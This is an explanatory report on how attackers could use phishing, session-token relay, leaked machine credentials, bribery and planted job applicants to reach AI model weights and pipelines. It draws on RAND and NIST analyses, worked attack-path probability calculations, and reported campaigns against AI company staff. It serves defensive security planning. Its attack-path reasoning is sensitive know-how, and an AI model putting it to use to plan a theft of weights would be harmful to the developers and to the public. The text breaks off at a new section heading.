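# Social engineering and leaked keys as routes to AI model weights and pipelines

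## What attackers want from an AI company, and who can reach it

Social engineering is deceiving a person to gain access to something or to prompt an action that helps an attacker. Its best-known form is phishing, which is deception by message. For example, an email leads an employee to a fake login page, where the employee types in a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one target, and voice phishing uses the telephone. Banks and ministries have faced these attacks for decades. Companies that develop AI models are newer targets, and they hold an unusual asset, a set of files that costs a fortune to produce but very little to use once someone has a copy.

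A model's weights are the numbers that it acquires in training and that make up its abilities. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect weights. It quoted reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning its structure before training. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers need to know it, one of them could memorise it and take it elsewhere, and the weights themselves may reveal it.

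### One model, from raw data to a customer

Weights are the main target, but attackers may also want other model artefacts, including saved checkpoints, fine-tuned add-ons, training data, and the code and settings that produce and serve the model. The location of these artefacts changes as the model is developed and deployed. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides an AI data centre into a computing zone, a storage zone, an access zone through which people and outside systems connect, and a management zone from which administrators configure the rest.

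Before training, there is only data and code. Raw text, pictures and video are kept in bulk storage, and programs turn them into tokens. Data engineers can reach this material, and so can some vendors, meaning the outside firms and contractors that supply a developer with data, software, hosting or labour.

Once the training run starts, the weights are held in the memory of many chips. Hardware in a large cluster fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to NIST, so the training job keeps saving checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights so far, to the storage zone. A checkpoint from the last days of a run may be worth nearly as much as the finished model. The researchers who started the run can usually reach it. So can the MLOps engineers, who maintain the pipeline (the automated chain of systems that trains, tests, stores and releases a model) and the servers that models run on.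 Storage administrators also have access, as do perhaps some employees of the cloud provider if the developer rents its machines. The training job has its own credentials, which it needs to write the files.

After training, copies of the model spread as researchers fine-tune it and staff use it internally before the public does. Outside evaluators may also test it for dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that how much their access adds to the risk of a leak depends on how the company grants it. Evaluators who work for several developers can also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

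At release, the pipeline packages the weights and copies them to the servers that answer customers. An ordinary customer sends questions through a gateway and receives answers, with no route to the files. A deployer is an organisation that runs or offers a model developed by someone else. If it runs the model on its own premises, the weights are stored there too, managed by administrators the developer did not hire. RAND treats on-premises deployment as a separate environment, alongside training, research, internal use and the public interface.

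Most of these people never need to read the weights. RAND observes that most uses do not require free access to the full set, so a company can put a narrow, copy-resistant interface between its staff and the files. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) reports that several developers have committed to limiting weight access to employees whose jobs require it. According to its published practices, Anthropic requires more than one party to authorise access to its development and deployment systems. Where that rule holds, an attacker who tricks one engineer gets only part of what they need. However, an administrator in the management zone may be able to give someone else access to the weights without ever working with them, so attackers have reason to deceive more people than just those who can open the files.

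### What "stolen" can mean

News reports of a "stolen" or "hacked" model run together events with different causes and very different consequences.

An attacker who copies the weights has the model permanently. The developer cannot cut off a copy that runs on someone else's machines, and its filters and logs are not included in the copied files. But frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND notes that this makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, for instance with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

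Altering the pipeline requires write access, whereas copying weights requires read access. The attacker doesn't need to move much data, because a few lines of code can be enough. An attacker who succeeds can run programs on the developer's machines, corrupt what the model learns, or pass a tampered product to every customer downstream. NIST gives two examples from the software around AI. In December 2022, a malicious package called torchtriton got into the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. In 2024, a criminal group named NullBulge poisoned code repositories on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Neither example is a theft of weights, though code that runs inside a training cluster could well become a step towards one. RAND makes roughly the same distinction, as its list of ways to steal weights includes compromised machine-learning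 software but not poisoned training data.

Someone can also use a restricted model without permission and without taking any files. A customer's key or an employee's login for an unreleased model is enough. The attacker can use the model's abilities for as long as the access lasts, often at someone else's expense, while the developer keeps its logs and can revoke the key. This is the mildest of the outcomes, but an attacker who collects enough questions and answers can train a smaller model to imitate the original, which is called distillation. The imitation may be good enough for a competitor even if it falls short of the original. NIST also calls distillation "model extraction", while RAND lists the two separately. The distinction is useful because extraction in the narrower sense means recovering some or all of a model's weights from its answers.

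A single stolen login can produce any or none of these results, depending on what the account is allowed to read, write or query.

### Passwords, tokens and keys

A credential is anything that proves identity to a system. A password, the most familiar kind, works repeatedly for anyone who has it. A second factor adds another sort of proof, often a six-digit code from a phone. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standard on logins for federal agencies, a site must accept each code only once, which prevents a thief from reusing it later. But a false login page can still relay the code to the genuine site while it is valid. According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, this is possible because a typed code is not tied to the session the person means to open. NIST therefore does not classify one-time codes as phishing-resistant, whether they come from an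 app or by text message.

The relay gives the thief a session token, which for immediate purposes is better than a password. A site issues this random secret after a successful login, and the browser presents it with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. NIST's *Session Management* explains that the token usually travels in a browser cookie and works as a bearer token, meaning the site accepts it from whoever presents it. The site checks the second factor at login and doesn't need to check it again until the session expires. Someone who copies the token, whether by relaying the login or by getting malicious software onto the employee's laptop, therefore doesn't need the second factor. NIST's earlier guidance, in *B.6 Session Management*, rated the ability to hijack a session as damaging as a failure of the login itself. Short sessions limit the harm.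 A newer remedy, the device-bound session, requires cryptographic proof that the browser holds the secret, so presenting the secret is no longer enough.

Hardware keys and passkeys protect against false login pages. A hardware key is a small device; a passkey is a similar credential stored on a phone or computer, often with copies on the owner's other devices. Either one holds a separate secret for each site's domain. At login, the browser passes along the domain it is actually connected to, and the device uses the secret for that domain to sign a fresh challenge. A look-alike domain has no matching secret, so the device cannot sign, and the employee has no code to type or read out over the telephone. This makes the login phishing-resistant. Under NIST's definition, such a login must work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", so it protects a tired or trusting employee as well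 as a suspicious one.

The protection covers little beyond that login. Malware can still steal an ordinary session token from the laptop afterwards. If the site still accepts a password and a code as a fallback, an attacker will ask for those instead. A help desk that registers a new key for a persuasive caller gives that caller access to the account, no matter how secure the key is.

A training job that saves checkpoints overnight has no one present to press the button on a hardware key, so it logs in with credentials made for programs. An API key is a long string that a program sends with its requests to a service. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. A deploy key lets a machine read from or publish to a code repository, model store or server. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), describes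 access tokens that do a similar job between servers, and refresh tokens that a program exchanges for new ones when the old expire. NIST warns that such tokens can stay valid long after the person who approved them has left the application. Many machine credentials work for whoever holds them, with no second factor. Their permissions may have been set hastily, years earlier, and if an engineer pastes such a credential into a public repository, anyone who finds it can do whatever those permissions allow.

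A company's login service uses a signing key to vouch for the tokens it issues. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe two attacks in which intruders forged these signed credentials. The intruders behind the SolarWinds compromise, which came to light in December 2020, forged signed login statements to bypass multifactor login at their victims. In the other attack, foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email systems and took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. The attackers did not have to fool the owner of each mailbox, so not every credential attack should be attributed to human error.

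### Who counts as deceived

An attacker may get a working login by deceiving an employee, by buying it from one, or by finding it in a public file. Only the deception is social engineering in the strict sense. RAND's list of 38 attack methods has separate entries for social engineering and the exploitation of exposed credentials under stolen access, and puts bribery and extortion under human intelligence. NIST instead uses a broad category of insider threat, which covers trusted people who steal, sabotage or unintentionally expose models. It also counts AI agents as insiders because they act with some autonomy inside the system. A count of "insider incidents" under that definition would mix spies with people who made a mistake, and much published breach data has this sort of problem.

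The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A hardware key stops a fake login page, but it doesn't stop an employee who wants to help the attacker or protect a deploy key in a public repository. Scanning for exposed keys doesn't protect an employee whom an attacker is deceiving by phone. Some measures help against all of these threats. RAND places insider defences in the third of its five security levels and notes that they also lower the risk from outsiders posing as insiders. That makes sense because the system has little information to distinguish an employee from an attacker using the employee's account, and tight permissions limit what either can do.

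A few cases are hard to classify. An insider who is being extorted has not been deceived but is not exactly willing either. An agent who gets a job at an AI company under a false name has used social engineering to deceive the recruiters. From the first day of work, that agent is also an insider who acts on purpose. RAND calls this candidate placement and classifies it as human intelligence. The deception of the recruiters explains how the attacker got in.

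### The claim

The claim to test is that, for a given attacker and target, deceiving a person or using a leaked key takes fewer resources or is more likely to succeed than exploiting software flaws, copying a model through its answers, or recruiting an insider.

It is less obvious than security folklore suggests that people are the weakest link at an AI company. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked what the field most needs. The ten most important areas included two kinds of hardware protection for weights but nothing specific to phishing or leaked keys. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the ranking concerned where progress would help, and phishing-resistant logins are already on sale. Some of the paper's authors also work for a firm that sells security testing to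 AI laboratories, an interest they disclose.

Which route is cheapest depends largely on the attacker. A petty criminal who wanted to break a well-maintained system would have to find or buy an unknown software flaw, and a convincing message costs far less. An intelligence service may already have a stock of such flaws. RAND points out that for such an actor, one more attack costs much less than building the capability, so phishing's usual price advantage may shrink or even reverse. The cheaper route is also not always the likelier to succeed. A phishing message costs almost nothing but often fails, after which the sender tries the next employee. A bribe is expensive, and the person who receives the offer may report it.

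The comparison also has to be between routes to the same outcome. Distillation yields only an imitation of the model, so its seemingly lower cost can't be compared directly with the cost of a break-in. Similarly, a phisher who gets into an employee's mailbox still has to get past a second approval and an egress limit to take a terabyte of weights. If that requires a software flaw, the cost of the flaw should be counted as part of the cost of the deception.

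## Expert threat models and the calculation of attack paths

Thefts of frontier models are too rare or too well hidden for anyone to count the routes thieves have taken, so the nearest substitute is expert judgement. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 interview study, provides the framework for that judgement. It lists 38 attack vectors (methods that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights) and defines five categories of attacker and five matching levels of security.

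### Thirty-eight methods, five kinds of attacker

RAND's 38 attack vectors fall into nine groups. In the first four, attackers run their own code on the developer's machines, use someone else's credentials, undermine the system that checks credentials, or bypass that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. A fifth group covers methods specific to AI, such as distillation. The remaining four cover hard-to-reach networks, physical intrusion, suppliers, and human intelligence, such as bribery. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that somebody had used it on a real system. Without such evidence, it could still include a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public.

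The categories of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), depend on what an attacker can put into a single operation.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
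| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders fit awkwardly into the third category. A disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars and far fewer than ten accomplices, but already has a badge and a login. RAND grouped insiders with the category's other attackers because a company has to invest about as much to defend against either.

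The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these categories in order. A company at SL2, for example, can probably stop most OC2 attackers, and one at SL3 can probably stop a crime syndicate or an insider. In 2024, RAND thought no company could yet reach SL5.

### How opinions became scores

RAND asked the experts how likely a single operation by each kind of attacker was to succeed with each vector. It then showed them tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. The scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), and each covers a wide band of 20 percentage points.

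Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than averages. It also disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a method is infeasible for attackers who have already used it. This rule probably raised the scores a little, because past attacks can disprove a claim that a method is infeasible, while little evidence could disprove a claim that it is easy.

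These are the scores for the routes that matter most here, with some alternatives for comparison:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Software flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual software flaws unknown to the maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
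| Bribery (extortion has the same scores) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting an agent among job applicants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

None of the 38 vectors scores higher than social engineering for any category of attacker, but at least one always ties with it. For amateurs, exposed credentials and a company's slowness to install updates score just as high. The scores hardly separate the routes for the strongest attackers, with nine vectors scoring 5 for OC4 and 20 scoring 5 for OC5. The table supports the view that people are the easiest way in mainly for weak and middling attackers, and mainly when compared with bribery, distillation and unknown software flaws. It gives much less support for the view that people are an easier way in than old, unpatched flaws.

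### Deception, keys, vendors and insiders

RAND considers social engineering cheap and low-risk for the attacker, and it doesn't think an ordinary second factor is enough to stop it. It cites a criminal phishing service that gets past such factors for $400 a month, which even RAND's weakest category of attacker can afford. At SL1, a company may still use codes from an app or a text message. At SL2, RAND asks for hardware keys on every sensitive interaction, including direct access to the weights, to code that can reach them, and to settings that affect the system's security. Employees have to use the key for each such action, or again after a short interval such as a minute. SL2 also includes regular training and drills in which the security team sends phishing messages to staff.

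RAND's entry for exposed credentials covers deploy keys left in public code, passwords on sticky notes, passwords that an employee reuses on a site that is later breached, and logins that a badly designed system reveals in transit. Amateurs and lone professionals both score 3 here, which may be because success depends less on the attacker's skill than on whether a credential is exposed.

Some credentials give an attacker much more access than others. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of protection, a few people may have "break glass" access for emergencies or legal compliance, which can extend to every relevant encryption key. These people may be operations engineers, work in the legal department, or deal with law enforcement. RAND worries that some of these departments have less technical expertise and are easier to attack. A company that trains and equips only its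 researchers would miss the people in these other roles.

Attacks through vendors with access to information score surprisingly low, at no more than 2 for any attacker short of a state. The other two kinds of supply-chain attack, through products a company uses and through outside code it builds in, both score 4 for a crime syndicate. One possible reason is that the attacker must first break into the vendor and may then find that it holds nothing useful. The categories also overlap. RAND lists the breach of the US government's personnel office under both social engineering and vendors, since it seems to have involved deception and a subcontractor's credential. A vendor's employee who gives away a login to the developer's systems could likewise belong in either row, though the two rows have very different scores. RAND calls for the security team to review every new vendor at SL2, and at SL3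 it allows no third-party service to access the weights.

The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. SL2 is not designed to stop them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. RAND also describes recruitment as involving a lot of deception. Recruiters can hide whom they work for and tailor their story to the employee's beliefs. They might appeal for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast. These employees hand over the material willingly but are wrong about who is receiving it, so some of what RAND scores as "bribes and cooperation" is social engineering by the ordinary definition.

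The experts largely agreed about the digital routes, including social engineering and exposed credentials. They disagreed much more about suppliers and human intelligence, and about the two strongest categories of attacker in general. The high scores at the top of the table are therefore more certain than the low score for vendors.

### An average company and a partial success

RAND told the experts to imagine the victim as an average technology company with SL1 security. Such a company uses text-message codes, gives new employees some training and doesn't require hardware keys, the main remedy for social engineering. The 5 for a crime syndicate's social engineering therefore shouldn't be applied to a developer whose engineers all log in with hardware keys. The ranking of attack routes could also be different at a well-defended company, because hardware keys do nothing about bribery.

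The scores are also hard to compare because RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly contributed to the attacker's ability to steal the weights, even if the attacker still needed other methods to finish. A login that brought the attacker one step nearer would count, but running code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions would not. The scores therefore set a first step, social engineering, against a finished (if inferior) model from distillation. The table also has no row for moving a full copy of the weights out over the company's own internet connection, the step at which many attacks would probably fail.

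The experts were also to consider whether the attacker would go ahead, given the costs and risks, so a score of 1 for extortion by amateurs may partly mean that amateurs wouldn't try it. Each score describes whichever member of the category is best at that attack. In OC3, that could be an insider for one attack and a crime syndicate for the next, so a path that combines several OC3 scores may assume a set of abilities that no real attacker has.

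RAND gives reasons to think its 2024 estimates could be too low. Many of its national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND also marked social engineering as a vector that could change very rapidly, and expected language models to improve targeted phishing before most other kinds of attack.

The table is therefore fairly good evidence that deceiving someone is a promising way to begin an attack. Finding the route most likely to reach the weights requires combining the steps.

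### Multiplying the steps

An attack path is a series of steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. If each step's chance takes for granted that the earlier steps have worked, the chance of completing the path is the product:

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Analysts often use logarithms to turn the product of the steps' chances into a sum, because the standard methods for finding the shortest route through a network add distances. They give each step a length of −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of its chance of success. A certain step has length 0, a step with a one-in-two chance has length 0.69, and a step with a one-in-a-hundred chance has length 4.6. The path with the smallest total length is the most likely to succeed. A computer can then search a map of thousands of accounts and servers the way it plans a car journey.

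The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker sends tailored messages to 40 engineers, each of whom has a 3% chance of giving up a login, though measured rates vary considerably from one message to another. The chance that none of them gives up a login is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, so the attacker has about a 70% chance of getting at least one. If the login gives the attacker a 20% chance of reaching the weights, and then a 30% chance of getting a copy out of the organization, the whole path has a 4.2% chance of success.

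The attacker could instead try a vendor with 20 staff, whose logins are a little less likely to lead to the weights, or look for a software flaw. The last row shows the engineers' path after the company issues hardware keys, which in this example cut each engineer's rate from 3% to 0.1%.

| Path | Gets in | Reaches the weights | Copy gets out | Whole path | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, ordinary logins | 70% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.2% | 3.16 |
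| Vendor's staff | 46% | 0.15 | 0.3 | 2.1% | 3.89 |
| Software flaw | 25% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5% | 4.20 |
| Engineers, hardware keys | 3.9% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.24% | 6.05 |

The 70% in the first row happens to fall within the 60 to 80% range that RAND's experts gave for social engineering by a lone professional. The chance of a theft by the same path is about a seventeenth of that 70%. The comparison is rough because RAND's definition of success is stricter than getting a login, but it shows that a theft can be unlikely even when one step is likely to succeed.

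When the company issues hardware keys, the engineers' path goes from the shortest of the three to the longest. The vendor's path becomes the shortest once the engineers' rate falls below about 1%, well before it reaches 0.1%. From then on, spending more on the engineers' logins doesn't change the attacker's best path.

A determined attacker may try all three paths. If the three ways of reaching the weights are independent and share the same last step, the overall chance of a theft is 7.2% before the hardware keys and 3.7% after. The keys make the engineers' path about 18 times less likely to succeed, but they only roughly halve the company's total risk. If the company instead cut the chance of getting a copy out from 0.3 to 0.03, the total risk would fall tenfold, because every path passes through that step. RAND gives a related warning that extra investment against one category of attack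 doesn't make up for a gap in another.

The calculation can also include cost. If the attacker can keep trying at the same odds, the expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. A phishing campaign with a hypothetical cost of $5,000 would average about $118,000 per theft, and a flaw that costs $100,000 would average about $6.7 million. RAND reports market prices for unknown flaws from $10,000 to $2.5 million, so the gap could be much narrower or much wider. The odds also rarely stay the same, since a failed attempt may alert the company.

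A company could use RAND's scores in the calculation instead of invented numbers, but the bands are too wide to give a useful answer. For example, a path with three steps that each score 3 has a chance of success anywhere between 6% and 22%.

### Chances that rise and fall together

The 70% figure assumes that the 40 engineers respond independently, but they share a mail filter, a training course and a chat channel where someone may post a warning. Extra targets help the attacker less when their responses are linked. Suppose that the filter blocks the campaign half the time, and that otherwise each engineer has a 6% chance of falling for it. Each engineer's average chance is still 3%, but the chance of at least one success drops from 70% to 46%, and the chance of completing the whole path drops to 2.7%. The same correction brings the vendor's path to 1.6%, barely above the software flaw.

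Dependence between steps tends to help the attacker. A company that is careless about who can reach the weights is probably also careless about what leaves its network. If half of all companies are lax, with chances of 0.35 and 0.55 for the last two steps, and the other half are strict, with 0.05 for both, the averages are still 0.2 and 0.3. But the engineers' path succeeds 6.9% of the time across all these companies, up from 4.2%, because the weak steps occur together. An analyst who multiplies industry averages will underestimate the danger to the lax companies and overestimate it for the strict ones.

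The example also assumes the attacker can use only one stolen login. With 40 targets, the attacker may get two or three, and these may give access to different systems. If each login has an independent 0.2 chance of reaching the weights, the path's chance of success rises to 6.4%.

These corrections are as large as the gaps between the paths, so the ranking of the paths is unreliable when the results are close. The calculation is more useful for finding which number matters most, which in this example is the chance of getting the copy out.

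### From a stolen login to a terabyte

At many companies, a researcher's stolen login may be enough to read all of a model's weights. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally), give users full access to the weights.

Its SL3 benchmark would replace that access with controlled interfaces. At most 100 people could run arbitrary code next to the weights, with a cap on its output. At most 50 could use an isolated network with direct access, and at most 20 could make copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, would have to approve each full copy. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to roughly the low tens of people, while others thought such a sharp cut was unnecessary or impractical.

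The size of the file also affects how long a theft takes. One terabyte is eight trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a decent home connection, it takes about 22 hours to send, so a thief could finish over a weekend. At 1 megabit a second it takes about 93 days, which gives the company more time to notice the traffic or cancel the login. Compression can shorten these times, so RAND advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

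RAND suggests egress limits far stricter than 1 megabit a second. It proposes that a server running researchers' own code should release a total of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. In its example, the server accepts any amount of code and data but releases only 400 kilobytes an hour. (RAND converts this to about 100 bits a second, but it is closer to 890.) A terabyte would take about 285 years to transfer at that speed.

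RAND also suggests a looser arrangement in which each approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month, with a limit of, for example, 50 accounts. An attacker with one stolen account would need more than 80 years to take a one-terabyte model. But an attacker who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes in a year, which is 60% of the model and far above the 1% target. Individual quotas therefore also need a cap on the total.

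At SL4, RAND moves the egress limit from software into hardware because it no longer trusts software to stop attackers of that class. The experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to it. Part of the difficulty must be that developers have legitimate reasons to move whole models, for instance to a new data centre. Somebody has to approve each transfer as an exception, which gives an attacker one more person to deceive.

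### Know-how fits through any gap

A developer's methods can be as valuable as its weights, and they take up almost no space. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They note that between 2012 and 2023, improvements in algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who learns a year's worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

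RAND's July 2026 study uses the same five categories of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and define five security levels specifically for insights. Their participants rated human intelligence and other non-digital routes as highly feasible for every category of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The participants were especially concerned about weaknesses in the developer's staff and procedures. Employees can give away an insight in casual conversation, in a conference talk or at a social event.

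In the path calculation, insights are much easier to steal than weights. A page of notes takes up about 3 kilobytes, so it gets out in 27 seconds under the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour that would hold a terabyte back for 285 years. An engineer who has memorised the page doesn't need the network at all. The last step, where a theft of weights is so likely to fail, is therefore hardly an obstacle. The step before it is easier too, because insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages, laptops and people's heads, so many more logins lead to something useful. If, in the invented example, a phished login has a 0.6 chance of reaching a valuable insight and the chance of getting it out is 0.95, the engineers' path succeeds 40% of the time instead of 4.2%.

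The two studies concern different assets, which helps explain why the participants' ratings seem to clash with the 2024 table, in which bribery and extortion score only 1 for amateurs and lone professionals. The newer study also gives a lot of weight to developers' mistakes, and an amateur who hears an engineer talk too freely at a conference doesn't have to bribe anyone. The ratings therefore don't mean that experts now think human routes to weights are easier than they used to be. They are also only indirect evidence about phishing, since an employee who explains a training method over dinner may have been careless without being deceived.

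Hardware keys and egress limits do little to stop researchers from revealing methods in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, staff and systems so that few people know a complete method and few machines hold one. They consider the first two security levels close to ordinary good practice. At the top two, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, vet them to government standards and house them in isolated facilities. They expect protecting methods to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, because a company can lock up a file without changing most researchers' daily work.

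## Cases in which AI companies' own staff were deceived or targeted

RAND's experts expected deception to work more often than not, even for a lone professional attacking an average technology company. Case reports of real attempts on AI companies' staff cover only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish. One of the best-documented attempts took place in 2024 and failed, according to the target.

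### One campaign, two reports

In May 2024, someone using a free email account wrote to people who worked on AI, claiming to have had problems with an AI tool and attaching a file that supposedly explained them. Anyone who opened the file would have seen an ordinary-looking document while malware installed itself in the background. *Security Brief*, by the American email-security company Proofpoint, reported that the campaign appeared to target fewer than ten people, all with a direct connection to a single leading AI organisation in the United States, which Proofpoint did not name. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* noted that such precise and limited campaigns are rare.

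Five months later, OpenAI announced that it had been a target, which Fiegerman (2024) reported on 9 October in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the attackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support and wrote to some employees at both their corporate and personal addresses. OpenAI's report and Proofpoint's almost certainly describe the same campaign, though news coverage can give the impression of two attacks on AI companies that year. The reports agree on the month, the name of the group, the malware and even the file name of the attachment, and OpenAI illustrated its account with a picture from Proofpoint.

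OpenAI says that its existing controls stopped the emails before they reached any corporate inbox, so the attackers got no weights and no access to the pipeline that way. It doesn't say what happened to the emails sent to personal addresses, which don't pass through a company's mail filter. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source whose security team had spotted the emails, so its own filter seems to have blocked the messages without anyone at the company realising who was behind them.

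If an employee had opened the file, a hardware security key would not have helped much, because these attackers never asked for a login. They wanted to run a program on the employee's computer that could record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files. The damage would then have depended on what that computer could access.

Both reports link the group to China, but they are not independent. Researchers at Cisco's threat-research arm, Talos, had found the malware in 2023 and suggested that its operators spoke Chinese. Proofpoint found the same traces of language and said it had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. OpenAI relied on the assessment of an unnamed "credible source". If that source was Proofpoint, as seems likely, the agreement between the three companies rests on some traces of language and a variant of old, widely available malware that Chinese-speaking attackers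 typically use.

The motive is also partly a guess. Proofpoint thought the group was probably after non-public information about generative AI, and noted that the campaign coincided with a news report of 8 May about American efforts to limit Chinese access to the technology. But Proofpoint's list of technical evidence shows that it first saw the attachment that same day, so the report is very unlikely to have prompted the attack. The choice of targets is better evidence that the group wanted information about AI. Earlier campaigns with the same malware had targeted a telecommunications company, a media organisation and a South Asian government body, while this one targeted a few people at one AI company.

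OpenAI had an unusual view of the attackers because they were also its customers. It found and banned ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the campaign. Their users had asked about known software flaws, for help with programs that send text messages in bulk, and about what subjects would interest government employees. They had also asked for variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI doesn't say whom the message was for, so although spies often pose as recruiters, the request isn't evidence that anyone tried to recruit AI engineers under false pretences. OpenAI judged that its 2024 models had given the group nothing it couldn't have found in public sources.

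### Impostors

Attackers can also use an AI company's name to deceive outsiders. In February 2026, hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Anthropic's Claude model. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* attributes the approach to a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. In July, the same group impersonated a former White House science official and an economist to invite experts onto a fake advisory committee on AI policy.

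The first emails were harmless. Those who replied received a link that led, through several steps, to a fake Microsoft login window, which relayed whatever they typed to Microsoft's real login service. The attackers could collect the password, second-factor code and session token together. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which stop this kind of relay. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic*, which also gives the February date, reports that Proofpoint had confirmed no successful break-in but warned that the campaign might be larger than what it had seen.

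The targets worked at think tanks, universities and law firms, so no developer's weights or pipeline were directly at stake. The danger to developers is indirect, because a policy analyst probably corresponds with people at AI companies, and an attacker who controls the analyst's mailbox can write to them as someone they know. Such an email would be much more persuasive than one about a software problem from a stranger with a free email account.

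Voice phishing avoids email filters. In February 2026, *Okta users warned as ShinyHunters expand vishing wave* (Williams, 2026) reported a growing campaign against companies that use Okta, a service that lets employees reach many of their employer's systems through one login. The attackers, whom researchers link to the criminal group ShinyHunters, combine phone calls with software that captures passwords and second-factor codes as the victim logs in. Google's threat-intelligence team suggested that a separate group might be using similar methods. It also described more aggressive extortion, including harassment of victim companies' employees.

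The warning concerned Okta's customers in general, so it is evidence of a threat to companies with that kind of login, which is weaker than evidence of an attack on an AI developer. Still, an extortionist can threaten to publish a stolen model without the skill or computing power to run it. Weights seem well suited to such a threat because the developer can't undo their release.

Anthropic says it has been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects more of them, in a filing it made before selling shares to the public, which Constantin (2026) quotes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The company also warns in the filing that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

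Nearly a third of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing deal with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies about to go public commonly list everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and most such warnings only concern what might happen. The statement about applicants is stronger because Anthropic says that this has already happened, but it doesn't give the number of applicants, how far any of them got, or who sent them.

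North Korea has a reputation for placing IT workers in remote jobs under false names, largely for the salaries, but Anthropic did not name a country in its statement. The motive affects the risk, because someone who only wants a salary has good reason to do the work and avoid attention, while a spy wants access to particular files. Either would have a genuine login and might sell it.

RAND's experts gave planting an agent the lowest score for every attacker below the level of a state. Anthropic's statement doesn't contradict them, since the scores rate the chance of success, and applying for a job takes little effort even if it rarely works. A false applicant must pass interviews and background checks, and then starts with only a new employee's access. In 2025, Anthropic announced several levels of staff clearance and permissions tied to each role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic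 will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. These should limit what an impostor can reach in the first months, if the company applies them strictly.

### People whom nobody had to deceive

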